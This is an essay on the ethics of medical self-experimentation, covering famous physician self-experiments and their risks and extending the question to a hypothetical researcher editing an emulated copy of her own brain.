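# Medical self-experimentation and the ethics of researchers editing copies of themselves

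## Why a researcher might experiment on a copy of herself

Self-experimentation is research in which an investigator is also a subject. Physicians have infected, injected and operated on themselves to test ideas they were not yet willing to test on patients, and many people think the physicians' consent made this permissible. Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave, and perhaps to feel, as that brain would. If emulation ever worked on people, a neuroscientist could test a change to the mind on a software copy of her brain without altering her own brain. She could also claim the permission that many people grant to the physicians, arguing that the mind is hers and that she agreed. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so anyone judging that claim has to work from medical history, research ethics and the philosophy of personal identity.

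### From a brain to a copy

The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared brain emulation to porting a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding what it does. Similarly, Hanson argued, scientists might learn how small units of the brain (synapses, cells, clusters of cells) change state in response to their neighbors, and still have little idea how the whole brain produces thought. They would then take one person's brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and model all the units together. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole model should respond to an input with the same sort of output as the original brain. Hanson called the result an upload.

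*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey, divides brain emulation into three steps. First, researchers record the activity of the living brain, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how fast or in what patterns the neurons fire. They then map the brain's structure. Today that means fixing a dead brain chemically, cutting it into sections that are often only tens of nanometers thick, imaging the sections under an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from one section to the next. Last, they build a computer model that fits both sets of data and connect it to a robotic or simulated body so that it has something to perceive and to move. (Hanson thought that an emulation with no link to the world would probably go crazy or attempt suicide.) Because the mapping step destroys the brain, a scenario in which the researcher survives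 her scan assumes both that emulation works and that a brain can be mapped without destroying it.

The same survey distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causal processes at some chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

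Outward behavior is a poor guide to whether a copy is an emulation or a mimic. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) joined the wiring of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a real fly, but they call it biologically meaningless. A researcher who hopes to learn about her own mind from a copy needs an emulation in the strict sense, because a convincing mimic would teach her about the mimic rather than about herself.

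Once an emulation is running, its owner can do with it most of what people do with other software. Hanson assumed that the hardware would let someone cheaply read out the full state of an emulated brain and write it in elsewhere. A stored, inactive state is a *backup*, from which the emulation can restart. If someone writes the state into a second machine while the first keeps running, there are two minds, which start out identical and grow less alike as their experiences differ. In this section, the *original* is a person who is scanned and goes on living. The emulation that starts from her scan is her *copy*, and it wakes with her memories up to the moment of scanning. An *edit* is a deliberate change to the copy's emulated brain, meant to alter how it thinks or feels.

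A mind can be copied without being understood, but predicting the effects of an edit requires understanding the mind. Hanson expected substantial modification to wait until people had learned much more about the brain's high-level organization, and he took that moment to be the end of the era he was describing. Anyone who edits before then works largely by trial and error, so a researcher has good reason to want a copy and a backup, and just as much reason to worry about harming the copy.

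### The state of the technology in 2026

No human emulation exists. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain simultaneously and individually; the nearest attempts covered roughly 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half of the nervous system in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Complete wiring maps, or connectomes, exist only for small animals. The newest, from September 2026, covers the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Earlier that year, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a whole fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and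 that the company had not released its new work, which connected the model to the body. After hobbyists began posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies." He explained that the map contains the number of connections between neurons but not the exact strength or delay of a synapse or the electrical properties of a cell, so modelers have to guess or fit these. For mice, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image the 70 million neurons and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing, though better software has since considerably reduced the checking needed. In the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses, about one cubic millimeter, researchers had fully checked 104 neurons.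 The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away."

### Proposals to try changes on copies

Zanichelli and colleagues note that clinicians see emulation as a way to test neurological and psychiatric treatments faster and at lower cost than in living bodies. Emulation would also allow better-controlled experiments, because each run could start from the same state. Hanson had noticed this by 1994, when he asked how values would change in a population of uploads. He thought investors who lent money to new copies would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values. Values might change even faster, he wrote, if someone combined crude modification techniques, "like the equivalent of neuroactive drugs or even torture," with reruns from identical starting points. "Of course I do not advocate such experiments,"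 Hanson added, though he expected that someone somewhere would run them if they worked. He also suspected that nobody would need to, since ordinary human values already vary so much. He was predicting abuse for profit, and did not suggest in this passage that a person should test edits on herself.

Being able to rerun an experiment on the same mind is nonetheless an advantage. In an ordinary trial, the treated and untreated groups also differ in other ways, and researchers recruit many people in the hope that these differences will cancel out. With a backup, they could start the same mind twice, change one copy and compare the two. If the change went badly, they could return to the backup and try a different change, although this would not help the copy that had already lived through the failure. The comparison would also hold only for that one mind, and other people might react differently.

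Holden Karnofsky described a gentler use of the same advantage in 2021, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on his blog Cold Takes. "Digital people" is his term for emulations and anything else in software that is relevantly like a person. Someone unsure whether meditation is worth the trouble could make a copy that devotes itself to meditation for several years, perhaps running faster than real time. If she liked the results, she could take up meditation herself and make all her future copies from the one that had benefited. Social scientists could compare many such cases, or set them up on purpose. It would be very hard today to find New Yorkers willing to let chance decide whether they move to Chicago, but experimenters could pay digital New Yorkers to make copies of themselves that move. A Chicago copy that later wished it had stayed could replace itself with a new copy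 of the New York version. Karnofsky concedes that this raises questions about personal identity but sets them aside, because for social science it is enough that some people would sign up on those terms. An ethics committee, the body that reviews research on people before it starts, could hardly avoid asking whether the replaced copy has gone home or died.

Karnofsky discusses in a footnote why the copy would cooperate. It might share the goal, as he says a copy of himself would in the meditation case. It might do the work in exchange for a pleasant retirement afterward. Or it might regard itself and the original as the same person, or at least care a great deal about someone so similar. The original can estimate beforehand how likely the copy is to agree by examining her own state of mind, since the copy will start with the same one, though the estimate could be wrong. Such cooperation is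 plausible for meditation, but less so for a procedure that could go badly wrong, where a person's enthusiasm may depend on expecting somebody else to undergo it.

The meditator and the Chicago copy live differently for a while, and their brains change as brains ordinarily do. An edit changes the brain directly rather than through experience, so Karnofsky's examples support editing only by extension.

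Karnofsky also warned in Cold Takes that without sufficient protection for informed consent, digital people would open the way to "an enormous amount of abuse." A companion piece, *Digital People FAQ*, describes a tolerable version of such a world, in which the law treats digital people as full persons. Someone must tell them what they are, nobody may significantly change their virtual surroundings without their consent, and the owner of the server must stop running any who ask to stop. Copies have rights of their own and owe their creators nothing. In the bad version, whoever owns a server may run anything on it, and Karnofsky's first example of what would follow is people making copies of themselves and experimenting on them. He thus presents experimenting on one's own copy both as a promising way to learn and as a mark of dystopia, depending on whether the copy has a say.

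If a copy felt nothing, editing it would be software testing and would wrong nobody. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that a copy would feel. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic devices that take the same inputs and give the same outputs, until she is in effect an emulation. She behaves as before and notices nothing. She never says that her experience is fading, because saying so would be a change in behavior, which the setup rules out. A skeptic can reply that the setup guarantees only that her reports stay the same, not that she still has the experiences she reports, which is the point in dispute. Karnofsky also cites a survey in which 56.5 percent of philosophers endorsed physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical. That figure doesn't measure views on emulation, but he expects that most of these physicalists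 would accept a sufficiently detailed emulation as conscious.

### Mara and the precedent argument

Suppose that a copy can feel, and that a neuroscientist named Mara signs a consent form on Monday for an experiment she designed. On Tuesday her laboratory scans her brain without harming her and keeps the scan as a backup. On Wednesday her copy wakes and remembers planning the study, signing the form and lying down in the scanner. On Thursday Mara edits the copy, but not herself, to enlarge its working memory, the capacity to hold a few things in mind while using them.

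The edit may do what Mara hopes, but it may also leave the copy confused, frightened or altered in character. She cannot rule this out in advance, and if she could, she would have little reason to run the experiment. The example favors Mara by assuming a faithful copy, a harmless scan and a consent form that she read and understood. Even so, the copy has not signed a consent form.

Mara's defense of what she does on Thursday is the *precedent argument*:

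1. A competent researcher may run risky experiments on herself.
2. An experiment on her copy is an experiment on herself, or at least one that her consent covers.
3. So she may run the experiment on her copy.

A critic of premise 1 can say that the history of self-experimentation shows what colleagues tolerated or admired, which may be more than they had reason to permit. The critic can also ask what the researcher adds to the science by being her own subject. In Mara's field the usual answer is the introspective report, the subject's own account of what a change to her mind is like, but it is unclear how much that report is worth when the investigator hopes for a particular result. The word "risky" raises a further objection, because many who accept self-experimentation in general believe in a risk ceiling, a limit that holds even when a competent adult agrees to exceed it. Backups complicate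 the ceiling, and Anders Sandberg, who has written on the ethics of emulation, has asked whether they could make even a lethal experiment acceptable.

Mara can support premise 2 by appealing to identity or to consent. If she appeals to identity, she has to show that the copy is Mara. By Wednesday there are two candidates, one in the laboratory and one in the computer, and both remember signing the form. Philosophers call it fission when one person continues as two or more later people with equal claims to be her, and they disagree about which of them, if any, she is. Even if the copy is Mara, it is odd that the woman who made the decision goes home on Thursday with her brain untouched. If she appeals to consent, she can admit that the copy is someone else or leave the matter open. But she then has to rely on advance consent, given before the scan to what will happen to the copy afterward,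 and explain why it still counts once the copy is awake and could answer for itself.

Whether the conclusion follows also depends on which route she takes. If the copy is Mara, in the sense of "herself" that premise 1 uses, the conclusion follows directly. If the copy is merely someone whom her consent covers, the conclusion follows only if consent is what makes self-experimentation permissible. A defender of the physicians might think so. But she might also think they were excused because they risked their own bodies and would have suffered for any mistake. On that view, Mara's form does not help her, because the copy, not Mara, would suffer for a mistake on Thursday.

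## What the self-experimenting physicians did and what it cost them

Mara's claim that a competent researcher may run risky experiments on herself owes much of its appeal to a handful of famous physicians, whose record is mixed. Some won Nobel Prizes, which makes it easy to approve of their method. But several died, at least one drew the wrong conclusion from a drink that left him nearly unharmed, and few worked entirely alone.

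### A catheter in the heart

In 1929 the German physician Werner Forssmann wanted to show that a doctor could reach a living person's heart through a vein, without opening the chest. He slid a urethral catheter, a thin tube made for draining the bladder, into a vein in his arm and pushed it until the tip lay in the right atrium, the chamber that receives blood returning from the body. He then had an X-ray taken to prove the tip was there.

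Forssmann's superiors are usually said to have refused him permission, but according to the Daily Herald, he merely doubted that he would get it. Only Forssmann ran the physical risk, but the nurse who helped him expected to be the subject herself and did not realize what he was about to do. A colleague tried to remove the catheter. Students had taken part alongside him in an earlier self-experiment with liver broth, which Aeon describes in *Should we celebrate the doctors who experiment on themselves*.

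His employer dismissed him over the catheter experiment, for which he shared a Nobel Prize in 1956. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (Unwin, Challis and colleagues, 2026) calls the experiment the foundation of interventional cardiology, the treatment of heart disease through catheters. One subject was enough to show that the procedure could be done. But before physicians used it routinely on patients, they needed to know how often a catheter would injure a vein or disturb the heartbeat, which nobody could learn from one X-ray.

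### Haldane's acid and alkali

The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane wanted to find out what happens to a person whose body becomes more acid or more alkaline, including how it feels. An animal would not do, because "it is difficult to be sure how a rabbit feels at any time," as he wrote in "On Being One's Own Rabbit," a 1920s essay reissued as an e-book by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2016). He and a colleague, H. W. Davies, experimented on each other. Haldane also wrote that he had no humanitarian motives.

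The two men could easily make their blood alkaline. Carbon dioxide makes blood acid, so they breathed fast and deeply to get rid of it, and they also ate up to three ounces of bicarbonate of soda. To make their blood acid, they sat in an airtight room where the air was 6 to 7 percent carbon dioxide. They panted as if they had just finished a boat race, their heads ached violently, and no one wanted to stay longer than two hours.

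Haldane needed something that would keep his body acidic for days. He tried drinking heavily diluted hydrochloric acid, but he could stand only a pint and calculated that he needed a gallon and a half. The body gets rid of about two-thirds of the hydrochloric acid it receives by combining it with ammonia and excreting the resulting ammonium chloride. A reaction that stops short of completion can generally run in reverse, so he expected that if he ate ammonium chloride, some of it would break down into ammonia and hydrochloric acid. His liver would then convert the ammonia into harmless urea, leaving the acid behind.

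This proved correct. Haldane took about an ounce a day for two or three days, and was breathless for another two or three. His blood lost about a tenth of its volume, he lost seven pounds in three days, and his liver stopped storing sugar. He had reproduced the shortness of breath that people suffer in the last stages of kidney disease and diabetes. Those patients have other chemical abnormalities besides excess acid, so physicians had been unsure which symptoms the acid alone caused.

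The work soon reached patients. In Heidelberg, Freudenberg and György were studying babies with tetany, a disease that cramps the hands, feet and face and sometimes the windpipe. Since too much alkali can bring on tetany, they suspected that acid might relieve it, but they could not safely give a baby hydrochloric acid to drink. After reading Haldane's paper they tried ammonium chloride, and the cramps cleared up in a few hours. The drug did not remove the cause, but it helped the babies through the fortnight or so that cod-liver oil took to work.

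Haldane denied that such experiments were dangerous "if they are done with intelligence." He advised choosing substances whose effects the experimenter roughly understands and which do not kill animals in small quantities, and raising the dose gradually. These rules are sensible, but they left him little room for error. By his own account, less than a third of the lethal dose of ammonium chloride does rather little and two-thirds is perfectly safe, so he aimed between the two and relied on his knowledge of biochemistry to estimate the lethal dose. His essay also describes an American researcher, Goldman, who breathed hard for about half an hour, gave a shrill cry and went into a general convulsion. Haldane's own longest spasm of the hands and face lasted an hour and a half. In long sessions the subject tended to fall asleep and stop breathing, so somebody had to sit beside him and prod him.

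### Marshall's drink

Barry Marshall, an Australian physician, believed that the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* caused gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Finding the bacterium in inflamed stomachs could not prove this, because it might thrive in stomachs that something else had inflamed. He needed to put it into a healthy stomach and see what happened, but the ethical rules in force by 1984 kept him from giving it to anyone else.

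Marshall had a biopsy and a gastroscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach through a flexible tube. He then swallowed a culture of the bacteria, developed gastritis, had a second gastroscopy and biopsy, and took an antibiotic. The first biopsy was important scientifically because without it, a skeptic could have replied that his stomach had been inflamed all along.

Marshall acted in private and without his institution's knowledge, according to Brabin and Brabin's *The relevance to medical science of doctors' self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (2024). If so, no ethics committee there could have approved the drink. His symptoms were minor and the gastritis cleared up on its own. But when Arthur Morris repeated the experiment in New Zealand in 1987, he suffered significant abdominal pain, and his infection persisted over three years. Marshall could not have known beforehand which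 course his own infection would take.

By drinking the bacterium, Marshall showed that it can cause gastritis in a healthy person, but not that it causes ulcers, because he did not get one. Later writers often confuse the two claims. Unwin and colleagues, for instance, credit the experiment with demonstrating that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. Marshall and his collaborator Robin Warren received the 2005 Nobel Prize for discovering the bacterium and its role in both conditions, which took much more evidence than this one experiment.

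### Carrión and Lazear

Daniel Carrión was a medical student in Peru, where doctors knew of two diseases that looked quite different: verruga peruana, which produced purple warts on the skin, and Oroya fever, an acute illness that could kill. In 1885 Carrión inoculated himself with blood from a patient's wart. He came down with Oroya fever, kept detailed notes on his condition and died after several weeks. His illness was good evidence that the two were forms of one disease. The authorities arrested a student who had helped him and charged him with murder, but later released him.

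Some physicians at the time thought such experiments should not be imitated. *No Right to Trifle with Human Life*, a notice in the *Medical Record* in 1886, described the man who inoculates himself with an unknown disease as "a fool, albeit a noble one." It did not mention Carrión. It argued that researchers could experiment on animals, and that nobody has a right to trifle with human life, even his own. Half a century later, Máxime Kuczyński-Godard, another doctor in Peru, injected himself with cultures of the bacterium that causes Oroya fever. Like Carrión, he developed the disease, but he survived it without antibiotics.

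In 1900, the US Army physician Walter Reed led a commission in Cuba that tested whether mosquitoes carry yellow fever. Its members had agreed to be bitten themselves and, in the words of a pledge that Hurley quotes, "subject themselves to the same risk that necessity compelled them to impose on others." Jesse Lazear, one of the members, let a mosquito that had fed on patients finish feeding on him, and he died of yellow fever. James Carroll, another member, fell severely ill and recovered, but died in 1907 of heart damage that the fever may have caused. Aristides Agramonte was bitten and remained well. Reed was never bitten, possibly because the Surgeon General had advised or ordered him not to experiment on himself.

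The "others" in the pledge were paid volunteers. *History of Human Challenge Studies* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020) describes the contract Reed's team asked them to sign. It offered $100 for two months, over $3,000 in 2019 dollars, and twice that to anyone who caught yellow fever. It described the expected risks and stated that people in Cuba had a high chance of catching the disease anyway and would get better care inside the study. Many historians treat the contract as an early form of informed consent, though one critic has argued that it did not say enough about the risk of death. Most of the volunteers caught the fever and none died. A later attempt to develop a vaccine in Cuba, using a similar form, killed three participants, and the public outcry ended the experiments. One of the dead was apparently Clara Maass, a nurse who had volunteered for repeated bites and whom Brabin and Brabin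 include among the self-experimenters.

According to *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, Reed thought that taking the same risk was the best justification researchers could offer for experimenting on others, and his commission's example helps explain why the Nuremberg Code of 1947 makes an exception for self-experimenting physicians. A researcher who shares the risk shows that she takes the danger seriously and isn't asking others to do what she would refuse to do, and in that sense Lazear's death made the experiments more honorable. But it didn't make them any safer for the other volunteers.

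### When the experimenter stays well

Max von Pettenkofer fared much better than Lazear in his self-experiment but learned less from it. Pettenkofer, a German authority on public health, disagreed with the bacteriologist Robert Koch about cholera. Koch held that a bacterium caused it, which favored quarantine, while Pettenkofer thought the bacterium alone could not cause serious disease. In 1892 he obtained a culture from one of Koch's colleagues and drank it in broth, with bicarbonate of soda so that nobody could say his stomach acid had killed the bacteria. His students had offered to drink it for him, but he refused. He became only mildly ill and claimed success. The modern view is that he had a mild case of cholera, perhaps because an earlier infection had left him partly immune.

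Two other scientists drank cholera bacteria in the same year. Rudolf Emmerich became sicker than the patient his culture came from, while Élie Metchnikoff had no symptoms. Someone who knew of only one of the three experiments could have concluded that the bacteria were dangerous, nearly harmless or completely harmless. Jamrozik and Selgelid mention two scientists who infected themselves that year, probably Pettenkofer and Emmerich, and report that people took the illness of one as significant evidence that the microbe causes the disease, so both sides could cite the same pair of experiments. Germany accepted the case for quarantine in a 1900 law, and Pettenkofer killed himself the following year.

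Experimenters who stayed well had misled governments before. In 1816 the French physician Nicolas Chervin drank large amounts of a yellow fever patient's black vomit without ill effect, and his report led to the end of French quarantine laws in 1828. Antoine Clot put pus from a plague patient into a cut in his skin in 1835, stayed well and became an influential opponent of the view that plague was contagious. England and Australia dropped their plague quarantines in 1841. Brabin and Brabin explain that experimenters of this period knew little about immunity or how the diseases spread. Mosquitoes transmit yellow fever, so Chervin's experiment did not test how people catch it.

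Vaccines make the same problem worse, because researchers who try a vaccine on themselves usually plan to give it to other people next. John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie each injected themselves with a polio vaccine in the 1930s and suffered little or no harm, but both vaccines later gave some children polio. In Spain in 1885, Jaime Ferrán tested a cholera vaccine on himself and then on thousands of others, some of whom died because virulent bacteria had survived in it. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in a hundred, the researcher who tries it first has a 99% chance of escaping serious harm, so her good health is very weak evidence that the vaccine is safe for the next hundred people.

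In a more recent case, the French scientist Daniel Zagury injected himself with his AIDS vaccine in 1986 because he didn't feel he could give it to anyone before he had tried it. Soon afterward, according to the Daily Herald, he gave it to a small group of children in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Three adults who received the vaccine later died. An investigation of Zagury ended without a case against him, but the US National Institutes of Health restricted its collaborations with him. Injecting himself may have eased his conscience, but it was no substitute for the children's consent or for proper evidence that the vaccine was safe.

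### Counting the dead

Anyone can find brave successes or pointless deaths by choosing the right stories, so figures would help. The best-known come from the physician Allen Weisse's *Self-Experimentation and Its Role in Medical Research* (2012). He took his cases from two earlier books, one by Lawrence Altman and one by Arsen Fiks. After leaving out 49 from before 1800, he had 465 instances over two centuries, with 8 deaths, a rate of 1.7 percent.

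He also judged that about nine in ten had succeeded, but reports of his study define success differently. The magazine Proto (2017) counts an experiment as a success if it gave valuable data or a result that supported the hypothesis. Futterman (2021), in *These Five Doctors Experimented on Themselves*, gives the figure as 89 percent and counts only results that supported the hypothesis. Neither definition is much of a guide to whether an experiment was worth doing. Pettenkofer thought his drink supported his hypothesis, which was wrong, and Carrión died from an inoculation that yielded valuable data.

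The 1.7 percent is a share of the cases recorded in two books, so it does not estimate the risk that a self-experimenter runs. Researchers seldom publish failures, and historians seldom remember them. *Testing The Most Curious Subject*, in The Scientist, notes that a failed self-experiment can endanger an investigator's reputation and funding, so he has a reason to keep quiet. Historians could easily miss even a death. In 1888 a short notice, *Death of Dr. C. K. Gregg*, reported that a Texas physician had been recording the effects of cocaine on himself when the drug apparently drove him temporarily insane and he shot himself. Edwin Katskee took a very large dose of cocaine in 1936 and tried to write notes on his office wall until he died. He is apparently missing from Weisse's eight deaths, since Hanley (2018) reports that none of them came after 1928.

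Harmless experiments also go unrecorded, which biases the death rate upward. Hanley, who defends self-experimentation, argues that the true number of self-experiments since 1975 far exceeds the 40 on record. A researcher who swallows a pill and feels nothing has little to publish. If thousands of such cases went unrecorded, the real death rate could be well below 1.7 percent. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind are missing, so the figure can't be corrected.

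Counts of the deaths also differ. Brabin and Brabin looked only at self-experiments with infections or with vaccines and other materials made from infectious agents. Their tables list 11 deaths in 182 self-experiments since 1767, or about 6 percent. All 11 experimenters died after 1800, so this one branch of medicine had more deaths than Weisse found across all branches. Some of the extra cases are debatable. A student in Paris inoculated himself with syphilis and then killed himself, and the zoologist Fritz Schaudinn died of an amoebic infection that he probably but not certainly gave himself. Brabin and Brabin warn that their list may still miss some deaths because nobody kept a register of them.

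Even the most famous cases can be doubtful. According to many histories, the surgeon John Hunter gave himself gonorrhea and syphilis in 1767, and Brabin and Brabin list him as his own subject. Jamrozik and Selgelid reply that no evidence from the time supports this, and that Hunter more likely infected somebody else. If they are right, people have been praising Hunter's courage for an experiment he did on a patient whose name nobody recorded.

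An average death rate would be hard to use even if every case were on record and everyone agreed on which deaths to count. *Self-censorship*, a 2025 paper on whether journals should publish self-experiments, notes that the deaths Weisse found often involved infectious disease. An average that combines Carrión's inoculation with a dose of liver broth doesn't describe the danger of either. It also leaves out injuries to people who survived, such as Brittingham, another of the self-experimenters Hurley describes. He had a severe reaction to transfusions from a woman with leukemia but continued, went into shock after an injection of blood from a patient with aplastic anemia, and turned out to have hepatitis.

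If somebody did establish the true rate and it was low, physicians who experimented on themselves would have been safer than their reputation suggests. Whether they were right to do it would still depend on what each of them knew beforehand, whether a slower method would have given the same answer, and what they did to the people around them. Forssmann and Marshall got important results quickly because they did not wait for permission. Carrión settled a real question about a deadly disease. Pettenkofer was just as brave and did not wait either, but the view he risked his life for was mistaken. He said that if the cholera had killed him, he would have died for science as a soldier dies in battle.

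## What counts as self-experimentation and why it has been defended

Historians use "self-experimentation" to describe both Pettenkofer, who drank a cholera culture alone, and Walter Reed's yellow fever commission, whose members also paid other men to share the risk. An argument that excuses Pettenkofer may not excuse the commission.

Self-experimentation has no agreed definition. A strict definition requires a single investigator to be the only subject, while a loose one requires only that investigators be among the volunteers. S. C. Gandevia of the University of New South Wales, writing about the ethics of the practice, proposed an intermediate test, under which a subject is a self-experimenter only if she would be a named author of any paper that came out of the study.

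### One investigator, one subject

Paul Golding, an independent researcher in Australia, fits the strict definition about as well as anyone can. In 2011, at age 58, he stopped eating nearly all foods that contain folate, a B vitamin. Medical teaching held that the body's stores of folate last about four months, largely because of an experiment that Victor Herbert had done on himself decades earlier. A newer model predicted that they would last for hundreds of days, and Golding's result favored it. *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* (Golding, 2014) reports that he lived for ten months mainly on white rice boiled and washed three times. His red blood cell count showed anemia after 469 days, and a bone marrow biopsy on day 575 confirmed the type that folate deficiency causes. He began eating normally again on day 586 and had recovered fully by day 772.

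Golding was the sole author and sole subject, but others helped him. Laboratories drew his blood every week, a physician sampled his bone marrow twice, and a psychiatrist followed his condition throughout. A strict definition of self-experimentation can reasonably require the researcher to be the only subject, but it should still allow help from others.

Trying something on a single subject is not necessarily an experiment. A doctor named Groves compared two bicycles on his ride to work and published the results in the BMJ's 2010 Christmas issue, which is known for odd but genuine studies. In *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, an editorial in the same issue, the health-law professor George Annas objected that Groves was choosing a bicycle rather than testing a hypothesis in search of general knowledge. Similar doubts apply to people who treat themselves. When the virologist Beata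 Halassy's breast cancer came back after surgery and chemotherapy, she injected the tumor with two viruses she had prepared in her own laboratory. The tumor shrank, and surgeons removed it. She had been in remission for 45 months when the case report appeared. The press presented her as the latest in the line of self-experimenters, but *Self-Experiment Rebooted. Historical and Ethical notes* classifies what she did as experimental self-therapy, which patients usually pursue outside the regulations. The difference matters ethically because Halassy, unlike Golding, could point to a possible benefit to her own health.

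Annas went much further, writing that when an investigator proposes to experiment only on himself, the activity is "self indulgence" and not research. That classification is hard to accept, because Golding had two conflicting models and a way to decide between them, which is what Annas had faulted Groves for lacking. Golding's risk may have been foolish, but he took it in the course of research.

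### Why self-experimentation has no plural

Another study in the same issue tested the Danish myth that people can get drunk through their feet. Peter Lommer Kristensen and two colleagues at a Danish hospital sat for three hours with their feet in three bottles' worth of vodka, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists dip toes into an old alcohol myth*. *Testing the validity of the Danish urban myth* (2010) reports that their blood alcohol, measured every half hour, never reached the detection limit of 10 milligrams per 100 milliliters. They also rated their self-confidence, urge to speak and spontaneous hugs on a scale from 0 to 10. Self-confidence and the urge to speak rose slightly at the start, "probably due to the setup."

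The doctors called this a "self experimental study." It passes Gandevia's test, since all three subjects were investigators who published the result, but it fails the strict definition because it had three subjects. Annas remarks in passing that "no plural exists for self experimentation," which is a reason to take that failure seriously. "They experimented on themselves" can mean that each doctor experimented on himself, or that the three together experimented on all three. If each had soaked his own feet on a different day, on his own initiative, there would have been three self-experiments. In a joint study, each doctor is also an investigator in an experiment on two other people. If the vodka had harmed one of them, the other two would have shared responsibility for injuring someone else. The injured doctor's consent would still matter a great deal, but, like an ordinary volunteer's,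 it would be consent to an experiment run partly by others. Haldane and Davies, who experimented on each other, were in the same position.

This matters less in the experiment with vodka and feet than in a larger group, such as the one in *Urine output on an intensive care unit* (Solomon, Kirwan and colleagues, 2010), from the same Christmas issue. The investigators suspected that doctors in intensive care were too busy to stay hydrated. Over 22 weekdays, junior doctors in a London unit measured their urine in a plastic jug, and the investigators compared it with the output of the patients in their care. On 19 of 87 shifts, the doctors' output was low enough that a patient would have been classed as at risk of kidney injury, and on one more shift it was in the range for actual injury. The odds of a low output were about twice as high for doctors as for patients. A monitoring committee stopped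 the study early on safety grounds, though several of the investigators had also reached the end of their time on the unit.

The study, called PARCHED, was only partly a self-experiment. Eighteen junior doctors were subjects and seven people signed the paper, including a consultant and an audit clerk, so at least eleven subjects were not authors in the usual sense. The paper also lists 34 "PARCHED investigators." If being on that list counts as authorship, more of the subjects may pass Gandevia's test, so the result depends on a journal's customs for giving credit. The patients fail the test either way, because they supplied half of the comparison but investigated nothing. Annas thought the group was right to go to an ethics committee, because there was more than one investigator-subject and because poor kidney function can kill.

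Eighteen of the 19 junior doctors on the unit volunteered. They received a personal reminder every day, the study was a common topic of conversation, and anyone who missed a day had forgotten. A specialist registrar decided which patients each doctor would see, and three of the authors were specialist registrars. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone felt pressured to join, and asking a colleague to use a jug is a small request. The same circumstances would look much more troubling if the investigators had been asking for bone marrow.

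Ethics committees call this undue influence. The Harvard Gazette's *Scientists discuss experiments on self* describes a panel at which Sarah Putney, who ran the human subjects office at Harvard's school of public health, said that undue influence is harder to spot than coercion. Peer pressure develops easily in a laboratory, even when nobody threatens a subordinate. Two researchers in the audience, Richard Cash and Andrew Binks, replied that protecting junior people should not mean overriding those who really want to take part.

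Gandevia's test does not help with a junior colleague who joins under pressure, and may even hide the problem. A student who lets her adviser infect her and is then named as an author counts as a self-experimenter by that test, although the promise of authorship may be part of what persuaded her. The *Medical Journal of Australia* published a case study of a 22-year-old student with an experimental hookworm infection, alongside an editorial, Van Der Weyden (2003), *Researchers as guinea pigs*, which said self-experimentation in Australia was "alive and well" and praised the researchers' courage. Cheng (2003), *"Self-experimentation" in vulnerable populations*, raised a similar ethical concern in a letter to the journal.

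A researcher who doses his relatives is easier to classify, because he is experimenting on other people. *Safety evaluation of topical applications of ethanol on the skin*, a review, describes a test, done long before the footbath, of whether alcohol passes through the skin. Investigators wrapped the legs of one adult and four children, aged seven to nine, in cotton soaked with 95 percent ethanol for four to nine hours and found no measurable alcohol in the blood. Suppose that the adult had been the investigator and the children his own. The loose definition would cover the study, since an investigator was among the subjects, but four of the five subjects would still be other people, however much he loved them. His love might make him more careful, but it might also make it harder for the children to refuse.

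The strict definition is therefore the safest for asking what a researcher's own choice can justify. The looser definitions help describe how scientists work, but they include people who did not design the study or could not easily refuse to take part.

### When the harm falls only on the chooser

Most defenders of the practice begin with liberty. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over someone against his will is to prevent harm to others. Applied to self-experimentation, the argument runs:

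1. Nobody may forcibly stop a competent adult from doing something except to prevent harm to others.
2. When an investigator is the only subject, any harm falls on him alone.
3. So nobody may forcibly stop him.

This conclusion does not imply that the experiment is wise or admirable, or that a university must lend its laboratory. In *Self-censorship*, the ethicists Jonathan Pugh, Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu accept a similar conclusion for self-experiments that are not clearly research and take place outside medical care. But they treat publication as a separate question. Once a researcher submits his results to a journal, other people will rely on them and perhaps imitate him, so the experiment has to meet the standards of research, including limits on risk.

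The claim that self-experimentation harms nobody else is often false. Halassy's viruses were live and could in principle have spread to people near her, though both had good safety records. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group called RaDVaC developed a nasal vaccine for its members to take. *Self-experimentation with vaccines*, by Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, describes how the group put the design, materials and protocols online, where anyone could use them to make a dose. If the vaccine did not work, people who trusted it might have taken fewer precautions and infected others. Some critics add that the public pays much of the cost of training scientists and loses out when they fall ill. This argument is too broad, because it would also justify forbidding scientists to climb mountains.

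A follower of Mill can accept the good examples and keep the principle. The examples are reasons to restrict experiments with contagious agents or home-made vaccines, but not Golding's experiment with rice.

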